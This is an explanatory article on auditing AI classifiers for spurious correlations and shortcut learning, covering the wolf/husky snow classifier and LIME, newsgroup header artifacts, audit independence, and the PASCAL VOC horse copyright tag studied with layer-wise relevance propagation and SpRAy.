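# Last-mile and independent audits of AI models for spurious correlations

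## Shortcuts in trained models and the purpose of an outside audit

An audit for spurious correlations checks how a trained AI model arrives at its answers. Such models learn from examples, which often contain a cue that goes along with the right answer but has nothing to do with the task, such as snow in photographs of wolves or a hospital's tag on an X-ray. A model that has learned the cue can do very well in its developers' tests and then fail where the cue is missing. Independent auditors, who neither built the model nor answer to those who did, try to find such cues before or during the model's use. "Last-mile analytics" has no settled technical definition. Here it means the checks that people make after a model is finished and before it is used.

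### Why an ordinary test misses the problem

Most of the models in question are classifiers, which take an input, such as a photograph, a sound recording or a job application, and return one label from a fixed list (wolf or husky, pneumonia or no pneumonia). Developers train a classifier on examples rather than writing its rules by hand. They collect inputs whose correct labels they already know, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match those labels as often as possible. The inputs used in this procedure are the training set. A model could match the training labels by memorizing them, so developers hold back some of the collected inputs as a test set and score the finished model on those.

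The collection is usually split at random. This makes the training and test sets alike, which is necessary for checking memorization, but it also means that every peculiarity of the collection appears in both sets in about the same proportion. If nine in ten training pictures of one class carry a watermark, about nine in ten test pictures of that class will too, and a model that merely detects the watermark will classify those pictures correctly.

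*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a small neural network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new images with the same layout correctly. When the researchers changed the layout, its performance fell to the level of random guessing, because it had learned positions instead of shapes. At least three rules fit the original images: shape, position, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller than the stars). Scores on images from the same source can't show which rule the network learned. A test set with shuffled positions can rule out the position rule, and one with shuffled sizes can rule out the pixel count, but each test covers only the rule that someone thought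 to check.

The same thing happens outside toy problems. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so average accuracy overstates how well a model will do elsewhere. Collecting more data in the same way does not help much because, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, even very large datasets usually keep their systematic biases.

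### Spurious correlations, shortcuts and artifacts

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes spurious correlations from shortcuts. A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the right answer that holds in the collected data but not in the task itself. It becomes a shortcut when a trained model uses it to make predictions, which doesn't always happen. For example, the stars and moons data linked position to shape, but a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in an image, could not have used that link. An auditor who finds a suspicious cue in the training data therefore has a reason to test the model, but not proof that the model uses the cue.

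Some spurious correlations exist in the world, and others come from the sampling. Waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds do, so even a perfect sample of bird photographs would show that correlation. Sampling creates a correlation when, for example, a photographer's signature happens to appear only on the waterbirds. The signature is an artifact, a feature left by how people collected or processed the data, as are watermarks, scanner marks and file formats. The choice of test depends on the source of the correlation. Pictures from a second photographer will probably lack the signature, so they expose a model that relied on it. But they may well show the waterbirds on water again, so they may not expose a model that relied on the water.

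Researchers understand fairly well, at least in outline, why training so often produces shortcuts. A label gives the right answer but not the reason for it, so a model can learn any cue that predicts the label. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, models tend to pick up the cue that is easier to learn or less noisy. For example, a white background is easier to learn than the shape of a muzzle.

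Much of the literature calls a model's reliance on shortcuts the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early 20th-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to the questioner's involuntary movements. The horse got 89% of answers right when it could see the questioner and 6% when it could not. Pfungst's method of removing the suspected cue and counting the right answers again also works for software. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of speech datasets, reports that Haynes and colleagues covered the lungs in chest X-rays and found that some COVID-19 classifiers performed as well as before, so those models were probably not relying on signs of disease.

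### A worked example

In a 2016 experiment by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, a classifier meant to distinguish wolves from huskies used snow as the sign of a wolf. Suppose a developer has 100 test photographs of the two animals, with most of the wolves on snow and most of the huskies on grass. Suppose also that the developer's model returns "wolf" for any picture with snow and "husky" for any picture without.

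| Subgroup | Photos in the collected test set | Correct | Photos in a balanced test set | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves on snow | 48 | 48 | 25 | 25 |
| Wolves on grass | 2 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Huskies on snow | 2 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Huskies on grass | 48 | 48 | 25 | 25 |
| All photos | 100 | 96 | 100 | 50 |

The snow detector scores 96% on the collected photographs. With 25 photographs in each row, the same model scores 50%, no better than chance, because the mix of photographs has changed. It scores 0% on wolves on grass.

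Each of the four rows is a subgroup of the test data, defined by a combination of answer and cue. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses subgroups to compare two measures. Average error weights each subgroup's error by its share of the data, while worst-group error is the highest error in any subgroup. For the snow detector, the average error is 4% in the collected set and 50% in the balanced one, but the worst-group error is 100% in both.

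Real models rarely rely on a shortcut this completely, and partial reliance is harder to notice. Let q be the share of photographs in which the ground matches the animal's usual surroundings, a the model's accuracy on those photographs and b its accuracy on the rest. Overall accuracy is q × a + (1 − q) × b. A model with a = 98% and b = 70% scores 96.9% on the collected set, where q is 0.96, and 84% on the balanced set, where q is 0.5. A second model with 95% accuracy in every subgroup scores 95% on both sets. A developer who chooses between them by accuracy on the collected set will keep the model with the shortcut.

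The developer could in principle check the rare subgroups in the collected data, but it contains only two wolves on grass. A model that recognizes 70% of such wolves in the long run gets both right about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so the developer often sees a perfect score. Someone has to collect more examples of wolves on grass; with 25, the chance of a perfect score drops to roughly one in 7,500. Delzer and Bender had the same problem with small samples in their experiments, where the rare subgroups were so small that choosing between models became unreliable.

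Averages also hide subgroup differences in deployed systems. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 4 million job applications screened by one vendor's algorithms. About 26% of the applications from Black applicants, and 15% of those from Asian applicants, went to positions where the outcomes were discriminatory by the standard of US federal guidelines. Fortune (2026) reported that pooling the positions into occupation groups was enough to mask this. According to HR Dive, the vendor, pymetrics, had earlier published pooled audits in which its tools showed no measurable bias. The study measured differences in selection rates and did not trace them to particular shortcuts, but pooling hides subgroup differences in the same way whatever their cause.

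### Four senses of "spurious"

The meaning of "spurious" is less settled than the snow example suggests. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night. Both depend on the moon, so their correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, yet a program that predicted tides from brightness might do reasonably well. Machine-learning researchers mostly use other criteria, and Bell and Wang identified four through a close reading of 65 papers. A cue may count as spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, because its link to the answer fails to generalize to new data, because a human doing the same task would not use it, or because using it does harm.

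The four criteria seem to roughly agree about the snow detector, which may be why the example is so popular. They conflict in other cases, such as software that flags abusive comments. Minority groups are the target of a great deal of online abuse, so a mention of such a group is correlated with abuse, in new data as much as in old. The cue therefore meets the generalization criterion, but it is harmful because the software then flags innocent sentences that contain the word "gay" or "lesbian". In medicine, conversely, a cue that fails one criterion may be desirable. Developers often want a system that outperforms doctors, so they might be looking for a cue that no doctor uses, which would fail only the test of human likeness.

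Whether a cue is relevant also depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* observes that if someone wanted to sort bird pictures by habitat, the water would be the intended cue and the bird's plumage the spurious one.

An auditor therefore has to choose a sense of "spurious" before testing, because each sense requires different evidence. To show that a cue is irrelevant, the auditor needs a written statement of the task. A claim about generalization requires a named place or population to which the model should generalize. Bell and Wang find that researchers rarely name one, and no model can generalize to every possible set of data. A claim about human likeness requires evidence of which cues people actually use, and people vary. They also recognize objects faster in familiar surroundings, though Geirhos and colleagues note that losing the context affects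 people much less than it affects neural networks. A claim about harm requires a definition of the harm and error rates for the people who would be harmed. An auditor who chooses after seeing the results can look for a sense in which the model passes, which the client may prefer.

The earlier definition of a spurious correlation as a link that does not belong to the task follows the relevance sense. Under this definition, whether a link is spurious depends mostly on how the task is stated, which developers often never write down.

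### Who does the checking

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of audit. In an internal audit, the developer's own employees examine the model. In an external audit, the examiners have no association with the developer and no privileged access to its systems. The third kind is what the paper's audit team, from Northeastern University, called a cooperative audit. The team examined pymetrics' hiring software, and pymetrics let it read the source code and internal documents. The paper's other authors came from pymetrics.

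Internal auditors have the most access, since they can inspect the training data, ask the people who collected it and rerun the training. But outsiders have little reason to trust their findings, and companies, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), seldom share them. Even an honest internal audit can miss shortcuts, because the team will usually test the model on data it already has, which contain the same artifacts as the training set.

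Fully external auditors can bring their own data and publish what they like, but their access to the model is limited, sometimes to submitting inputs and reading outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, describes a similar dilemma in which companies' assessments of themselves have access but lack credibility, while outside assessments tend to have credibility but lack access. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, treats the two as complementary and says in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that self-assessments will often be the starting point for independent ones.

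A cooperative audit tries to get both advantages by accepting some limits. Wilson and colleagues report that pymetrics funded the auditors through a grant to their university, and paid all of it before they delivered their findings. The auditors kept their test methods secret from the company and had the final say over what they wrote. In return, they agreed beforehand not to question the company's chosen measure of fairness and not to test combined groups such as Asian women. The second concession is significant because averages can hide problems in small subgroups. The audit still has value, but a reader has to check what the auditors agreed to leave out.

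The other common terms, first-, second- and third-party audit, are of limited help because authors use them differently. In *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a second-party audit is one performed by a consultancy that the developer hires. In *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), a second party is another team in the same organization, a related organization or a customer. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call the hired outsider an "external" auditor and count journalists and non-profits as third parties. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that the work of journalists and non-profits is not conventionally considered auditing, and that a paid consultant may not count as external. A claim that a model has passed a third-party audit could therefore mean several things. *Pragmatic auditing* treats the auditor's relation to the developer and the auditor's access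 as separate questions, which seems the most useful approach.

Audits also differ in timing. Cen and Alur distinguish prospective audits, which take place before release or test situations that have not yet come up, from retrospective audits, which examine what a system has already done. Last-mile checks are prospective. They examine the model that people will use before any patient or job applicant has depended on it.

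### What the auditor has to find out

An auditor looking for shortcuts has to determine which cues the model could be using, whether it uses them, and how much that changes its results.

The first step, identifying a possible cue, is the most open-ended. An auditor has to think of snow before making the table of wolves and huskies, and then someone has to label every photograph as snowy or not. Delzer and Bender found that such labels are rarely available in practice, and that an automated method for finding the subgroups struggled when the cue was complex or the rare subgroups were very small. Geirhos and colleagues mention that neural networks also pick up fine patterns in images that the human eye can hardly detect.

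The second question is about the model, not the data, so the auditor has to experiment on the model by changing the snow but not the wolf and seeing whether the model's answer changes.

The third depends on where the model will be used. A model that detects only snow will still score 96% in a park where 96 out of 100 photographs show either a wolf on snow or a husky on ground without snow, but in a park with no snow it will label every wolf a husky.

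## The wolf and husky classifier that detected snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) built the wolf and husky classifier in *Why Should I Trust You?* to test LIME, their tool for explaining a model's predictions. They needed a model with a known flaw so that they could check whether people who saw the explanations would notice the flaw. The classifier was a real model, but nobody used it to identify animals.

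### A model built to fail

The researchers started with Inception, a neural network that Google had trained to recognize objects. They ran each photograph through the network's early layers, which turn an image into a list of numbers describing simple features such as edges and areas of color. They then trained a logistic regression, which multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into the probability that the animal is a wolf.

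The researchers trained the classifier on 20 photographs, which they picked by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it returned "wolf" when the picture had snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's color, position or pose. Calling it a "snow detector" is therefore a slight simplification. It may have responded to any pale area at the bottom of the picture, in which case it would also have labeled a husky on a white beach as a wolf. An auditor who defines a cue too narrowly can miss some of the failures.

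Ribeiro and colleagues state that they "trained this bad classifier intentionally", but people who retell the story often leave this out. A University of California, Irvine news report on a 2017 talk by Singh describes a classifier that one of his students made in a few hours and seemed to work at first. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on AI folklore, quotes another 2017 account in which the network learned to detect snow by mistake. The essay is mainly about an older story, probably untrue, in which an army's neural network was supposed to find tanks in photographs but learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. In Data Skeptic's *Trusting Machine Learning Models with LIME*, a 2016 podcast interview, Ribeiro said that the wolf experiment was an attempt to replicate the tank story, though he didn't know how true that story was.

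Because the researchers planted the flaw, the experiment can only test whether an explanation tool helps people notice a shortcut that is definitely there. It doesn't measure how often developers end up with a model with such a shortcut by accident.

### How LIME explains a prediction

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It explains one prediction at a time, and it works on any classifier because it needs only black-box access, which means permission to send inputs and see outputs. It doesn't need the training data either. This makes it attractive to outside auditors. The basic idea is to hide parts of the input and see how the output changes. For a photograph, the procedure has five steps:

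1. Divide the photograph into patches of neighboring pixels with similar colors, known as superpixels.
2. Make many altered copies of the photograph, each with a random set of patches hidden under a flat color.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output, such as the probability of "wolf".
4. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a small linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from which patches are visible, and show the patches with the largest weights.

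The result is an attribution map, a picture that marks how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues write the last two steps as an optimization problem:

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimizes L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here x is the photograph, f is the model under examination, and f(x) is its predicted probability of "wolf" for x. G is the set of simple models that LIME can choose from, g is any one of them, and ξ(x) is the one chosen as the explanation. L measures how badly g approximates f in the neighborhood of x, which πₓ defines, and Ω(g) is a penalty for g's complexity.

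In the paper's experiments G contains only linear models, so g adds up one weight for each visible patch. The error L is

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over all the altered copies. Each copy is a picture z, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which of its patches are visible. The full model receives the picture, while the simple model receives only the list. The squared difference between their outputs is the error on that copy, and πₓ(z) is the weight of the copy:

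πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D(x, z) is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. A copy with one hidden patch therefore gets more weight than a copy with almost every patch hidden.

The penalty Ω(g) is zero if g uses at most K patches and infinite if it uses more, so it limits the explanation to K patches. Finding the best K patches exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero, and then fits the weights of the chosen patches by least squares. In 2016, LIME took about ten minutes to explain one prediction of the full Inception network. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) reports 4.4 seconds per photograph for LIME's default settings on a later version of Inception, so speed is no longer much of an obstacle.

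### One husky photograph

In the experiment, the classifier labeled one photograph of a husky on snow as a wolf. LIME's explanation shows patches of the snowy background and grays out the dog. The paper doesn't give the numbers behind this explanation, but a simplified example with invented numbers shows how LIME produces it.

Suppose the photograph has only four patches: the dog's head, the dog's body, the snow on the left and the snow on the right. Suppose the model's probability of "wolf" is 0.9 when both patches of snow are visible, 0.5 when one is and 0.1 when neither is. Let D² be the number of hidden patches, and let σ² be 2. Six of the 16 possible copies then look like this:

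| Hidden patches | Model's probability of "wolf" | Weight of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Head | 0.9 | 0.61 |
| Snow on the left | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| Head and body | 0.9 | 0.37 |
| Both patches of snow | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| All four | 0.1 | 0.14 |

Hiding the head, or the head and body together, doesn't change the probability, so both patches of dog get a weight of 0. Hiding the snow on the left lowers the probability by 0.4, and hiding all the snow lowers it by 0.8, so each patch of snow gets a weight of 0.4. The constant is 0.1, the classifier's output when everything is hidden. This linear model reproduces all six outputs exactly. With K = 2, LIME shows only the two patches of snow.

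The example works so well because the invented model is linear in the patches. If its output were instead 0.9 when either patch of snow is visible and 0.1 only when both are hidden, no linear model would fit it exactly. If all 16 copies counted equally, the best fit would give each patch of snow a weight of 0.4, but its prediction would be off by 0.2 on every copy. If only copies with at most one hidden patch counted, all the weights would be zero, because hiding any single patch leaves the output at 0.9, and the map would be blank even though the model depends entirely on snow. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear explanation may be unfaithful when the model is strongly non-linear close to the original input. They suggest measuring the fit's error and giving it to the user with the explanation, which seems like a minimum requirement for an audit.

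### Settings that change the map

Some evidence suggests that LIME's explanations are faithful for text, where it hides words instead of image patches. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that used at most ten words for any prediction, so they knew which words mattered, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. For images, the explanations depend more on the settings.

One of these is the color that covers the hidden patches. The 2016 paper describes graying them out, but the software's default is to fill each patch with its own average color. An even patch of snow filled with its average color is still nearly white, so a snow detector might barely respond to the change. Lindl and colleagues report that LIME works poorly when the fill resembles the patch it replaces. They tried eight ways of choosing the fill color on a photograph of a band-aid, and LIME didn't rank the band-aid first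 with any of them. The band-aid ranked first when they used a second neural network to paint a plausible background over the hidden patches.

van Busschbach (2023), in *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME*, repeated the wolf experiment for a bachelor's thesis, with new photographs and a simpler classifier trained on raw pixels. LIME again marked the snow, but the exact patches changed with the fill color, the number of altered copies and the random seed. This is a small piece of evidence, from 30 photographs and a classifier that got only 70% of its test pictures right. The thesis also turned up a more basic problem. For a husky without snow, every patch got a weight of zero. The classifier had returned "husky" because there was no snow, and covering patches with gray never adds any. Hiding patches can reveal a cue that is in the picture, but it can't reveal that a prediction depends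 on a cue being absent. For a classifier like this one, LIME may therefore have nothing to show for many of the "husky" predictions.

LIME's results also depend on how the image is divided into patches. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier that sorts scanned pages into types such as invoices and forms. Earlier work had shown that classifiers trained on the same collection of pages often rely on identification codes printed on them. Telnoff and colleagues ran LIME on 60 documents, once with patches drawn around each piece of text and once with a standard method that groups similar pixels. With the text patches, LIME ranked the code first in 15 documents. With the standard patches, it ranked the code in the top five in only five of those 15, and the code's average rank in the other ten was about 39. The code is small, so the standard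 method merged it with the blank paper around it. The standard method handles snow well because snow fills large, even areas.

Some cues have no specific location in an image. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". Because the tone covers the whole picture, no set of visible patches can explain the prediction.

### The study with 27 students

Ribeiro and colleagues showed the snow classifier to 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Each student first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, and the two errors were the husky on snow and a wolf without snow labeled a husky. The researchers asked whether the students trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then showed the same photographs with LIME's explanations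 and repeated the questions. Three evaluators read the answers and judged whether each student had named snow or the background as a possible cue.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The changes are probably too large to be due to chance. If seven students lost trust and none gained it, the probability of such a one-sided result by chance would be 1 in 64. If 13 students began naming snow and none stopped, it would be about 1 in 4,000. The paper gives only totals, so the real changes may have been less one-sided. The sample is also too small for precise estimates. A result of 3 out of 27 is compatible with a true share from about 4% to 28%.

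It is harder to tell what caused the changes, because the study had no control group. The students answered the same questions twice about the same ten photographs. The second round gave them more time to compare the pictures, and being asked again whether they trusted the model hinted that perhaps they shouldn't. The two errors were also a strong clue, and 12 students had named snow before they saw any explanation. *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) cites the paper as one of many human studies that demonstrate a method's feasibility without comparing it to a baseline.

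The study also didn't include a sound model. The right response to the snow classifier was distrust, so a tool that made people suspicious of every model would have done just as well. An auditor needs a tool that raises suspicion of bad models but not of good ones. To test this, the researchers could have trained another classifier on photos of wolves and huskies with mixed backgrounds and shown some students its explanations. Ribeiro told Data Skeptic that it is easy to measure whether people notice an untrustworthy model, but that he didn't know how to measure trust in a trustworthy one.

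Since 25 of the 27 students named snow and three trusted the model, at least one student must have done both. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) saw the same thing in their pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, where participants judged a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. An explanation tool mainly helps people find a shortcut, and deciding whether the shortcut disqualifies the model is a separate step.

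### Later studies with comparison groups

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger version of the experiment that fixed several of these problems. They trained a model on a similarly biased set of wolves and huskies and recruited 242 people online for this task, each in one of eight groups. One group saw photographs with the model's outputs and no explanation. Another saw maps that had nothing to do with the model, in case any extra picture makes people pay more attention. The other six each saw maps from a different explanation method. In each of three rounds, participants studied five examples and then predicted the model's output for seven new photographs without explanations. Half of the outputs were wrong, so recognizing the animals didn't help participants predict them.

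In the last round, the group without explanations predicted 62.9% of the outputs correctly, and the group with irrelevant maps predicted 61.4%. The group that used Grad-CAM, which computes its maps from the network's internal activations, reached 84.1%. The Occlusion and SmoothGrad groups reached about 78%. Over the three rounds, only these three methods had a statistically significant advantage over no explanation. LIME was not among the six methods tested, but Occlusion, like LIME, works by hiding parts of the image. These results are considerably better evidence than the student study's that attribution maps help people discover a background cue.

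The result did not carry over to a harder task. None of the six methods helped participants predict when a standard image classifier would confuse kit foxes with red foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a map shows where the important pixels are, but not what about them matters. If a map marks a fox's ear, the cue could be its shape, color or texture. The wolf experiment was easier because almost anyone can name the cue when a map marks snow. A later test on X-ray models with planted shortcuts found that explanation tools can miss cues the user doesn't already suspect.

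For a cue as obvious as snow, an auditor may not need an explanation tool. Sixt and colleagues tested 240 people on computer-generated animals with subtler cues. One group saw only a grid of pictures sorted by the model's output, while the others saw one of two kinds of explanation. The grid group did better than people given one kind of explanation and about as well as people given the other. The study did not test LIME, but a grid would probably have revealed the snow cue immediately, since the "wolf" column would have been full of pale backgrounds. The auditor could then check by showing the classifier the same husky on grass, as later studies of object recognition did with other subjects.

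### The newsgroup classifiers

The 2016 paper also examines a shortcut that nobody planted. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a common type of classifier, to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity by the words they contained. The posts came from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts that researchers have long used as a benchmark. The classifier got 94.0% of the standard test set right.

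LIME's explanations for this model included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. People's names also predicted the group. Ribeiro told Data Skeptic that the name Keith appeared in 12% of the atheism posts, because of one prolific writer, and in none of the Christianity posts. Such words are artifacts of whose messages happened to be in the collection and how the software stored them. The test set came from the same collection, so using them raised the model's test score.

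The researchers then removed many of these words by hand and trained the same kind of classifier on the cleaned data. To compare the two classifiers, they collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity as external test data, meaning data from a source that supplied none of the training data.

| | Standard test set | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 94.0% | 57.3% |
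| Cleaned classifier | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer who relied on the standard test would have chosen the original classifier, which scored 5.4 percentage points higher. On the web pages, it scored 11.7 points lower than the cleaned classifier and not much better than chance. The cleaned classifier also scored almost 20 points lower on the web pages than on the standard test. The hand cleaning may have missed some artifacts, but web pages also differ from discussion posts in style and vocabulary, and the two scores aren't enough to tell how much each contributed to the drop.

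This experiment is more relevant to real audits than the one with wolves. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers for this task that would not generalize, and participants in an earlier study did not notice the problem even after looking at many of a classifier's mistakes.

### Choosing which explanations to show

Each LIME explanation covers one prediction, and reading thousands of them is impractical. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added SP-LIME, a procedure that selects a small number of examples for a person to inspect. It first runs LIME on every document in a set. It then gives each word an importance score, the square root of the sum of the word's absolute weights across all the explanations, so words that help explain many predictions score highly. The coverage of a group of documents is the total importance of the words that appear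 in at least one of their explanations. The person decides how many documents to read, and SP-LIME looks for the group of that size with the highest coverage.

Coverage counts each word only once, so a document adds nothing if its explanation only repeats words already covered. Finding the best selection is computationally intractable for large sets, so SP-LIME adds one document at a time, always choosing the one that raises coverage the most. This guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

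The method favors common cues, so a word that affects only a few predictions scores low and may never reach the reader, even if those predictions are the harmful ones. The researchers also left the image version for future work because image patches, unlike words, have no obvious way to be matched from one example to another.

They tested the procedure on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants saw explanations from the two newsgroup classifiers side by side, with up to six words for each of six documents, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. Each version of the test had 100 participants. With LIME and SP-LIME together, 89% picked the cleaned classifier, according to Ribeiro's interview. Participants did less well when the documents were selected randomly, or when the explanations came from a simpler method that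 removes the most influential words one after another. Every version showed some kind of explanation, so the test doesn't show how people would have done with only the posts and the predictions. But the web pages gave the test an objective right answer, which the student study lacked.

In another experiment, participants marked words that the original classifier shouldn't use, and the researchers retrained it without those words. Ten people made the first round of deletions, and two more rounds with new participants produced 250 classifiers. The three rounds took just under 11 minutes of a person's time in total. Ribeiro told Data Skeptic that average accuracy on the web pages rose from 57% to around 72%, higher than the 69.0% he had achieved by cleaning the data himself. The participants had never seen the web pages and were not experts in machine learning, but they knew that a name like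 Keith has nothing to do with atheism. Ribeiro said in the same interview that he didn't know how useful LIME would be for genome data, where people may have little intuition about which features should matter.

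## The horse classifier that read a photographer's tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a shortcut that nobody had planted, unlike the snow shortcut that Ribeiro and colleagues created deliberately. It came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers on 20 kinds of object, including horses, boats and aeroplanes. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag at the bottom or bottom left. These photographs all came from one online collection, and one of the classifiers in the study had learned to detect the tag.

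### Two classifiers with almost the same score

The classifier that used the tag was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that measures small patterns of edges across a photograph, summarizes them as a long list of numbers and weights each number. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared it with a deep neural network, which they trained on PASCAL VOC photographs after it had learned to recognize 1,000 kinds of object from ImageNet, a much larger collection. The table gives each model's average precision, which is high when a model ranks the photographs that contain an object above those that don't.

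| | Fisher vector classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Boat | 70.9% | 77.2% |
| Sheep | 49.6% | 74.0% |
| Average of all 20 classes | 60.0% | 72.1% |

The two models classify horses about equally well, but the neural network's attribution maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the corner with the tag. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse, and the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier changed its prediction from car to horse.

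These edits are counterfactual tests on individual pictures. They show that the tag can decide the answer, but measuring how often it does would require a flip rate over many pictures. The researchers also split the test photographs by whether they had the tag. The Fisher vector classifier recognized a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the neural network recognized about the same share of both.

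Splitting the images in the same way by whether they contained a show-jumping hurdle was misleading. Both models seemed to do better on horses with hurdles, but the neural network's maps highlighted the horse in mid-jump, not the hurdle. Horses jumping toward the camera have a distinctive shape, so comparing subgroups could not separate the effect of that shape from the effect of the hurdle.

A high score did not mean that the classifier was using a legitimate cue. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015), an earlier paper by much the same group, reported that the Fisher vector classifier recognized sheep largely by the texture of their wool, a legitimate cue, but did badly on them. It did much better on boats, which it recognized by the water below them. When Lapuschkin and colleagues gave it a picture of a shipwreck on land, it labeled the picture "aeroplane".

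The researchers suggest several reasons why only one model used the tag. The Fisher vector classifier computes separate numbers for different areas of the picture, which makes it easy to put a large weight on one corner. PASCAL VOC is also small, whereas the neural network had already been trained on many ImageNet pictures of horses and zebras. The comparison can't show which reason matters most, because the models differed in both design and training data.

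### How layer-wise relevance propagation works

The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. Unlike LIME, it hides nothing and works backward through the model's own calculations. It starts with the model's score for a class, such as "horse", and divides that score among the units in the layer before, in proportion to how much each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until every pixel has a share, called its relevance. The basic rule is

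R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) × R_j

Here R_j is the relevance of unit j in the later layer, and z_ij is the contribution of unit i to unit j, usually the activation of unit i times the weight of the connection. For each j, the fractions add up to 1, so the pixel relevances add up to the original score.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the score for "horse" is 0.9 and unit A contributes twice as much to it as unit B. LRP assigns 0.6 to A and 0.3 to B. If three quarters of A's input comes from the tag and the rest from the horse, A passes 0.45 to the tag and 0.15 to the horse. If a third of B's input comes from the tag and the rest from the horse, B passes 0.1 to the tag and 0.2 to the horse. The tag ends up with 0.55 and the horse with 0.35.

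Researchers use variants of this rule for different kinds of layer, and the choice affects how the map looks. Relevance can also be negative. In the Fisher vector classifier's maps for "boat", parts of the boats had negative relevance because they blocked the view of the water.

LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass, while LIME needs many altered copies of the image. But LRP requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's internal parameters and computations. It also only divides up the model's score and doesn't calculate what the score would have been without the tag. The researchers had to edit the pictures to find that out.

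### From single maps to a whole collection

Someone still has to look at the maps, and nobody can look at thousands of them carefully. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which they describe as addressing "the last mile of explanation". It has four steps:

1. Compute an LRP map for every photograph in a class.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20 squares.
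3. Group similar maps with a clustering algorithm.
4. Have a person inspect the unusual clusters, together with the photographs they came from.

Shrinking the maps makes the later steps faster. It also avoids the problem that kept Ribeiro and colleagues from extending SP-LIME to images, because a square in a fixed grid has the same position in every map.

The clustering step first links each map to its most similar neighbors. Let w_ij be 1 if there is a link between maps i and j, and 0 otherwise. Let W be the matrix of these values, and let D be a matrix with each map's number of links on its diagonal. The algorithm computes the eigenvalues of

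L = D − W

If the maps fall into completely separate groups, L has one eigenvalue of zero for each group. This is because multiplying L by a list with a 1 for every map in one group and a 0 for every other map gives zero for every map. For a map in the group, the result is its total number of links minus its number of links within the group, which is zero because all its links are within the group. A map outside the group has no links to it, so its result is also zero. Real groups usually overlap a little, so the eigenvalues are close to zero, and the number of them before a sudden jump to larger values suggests how many groups there are. The researchers rescaled L so that they could compare classes of different sizes.

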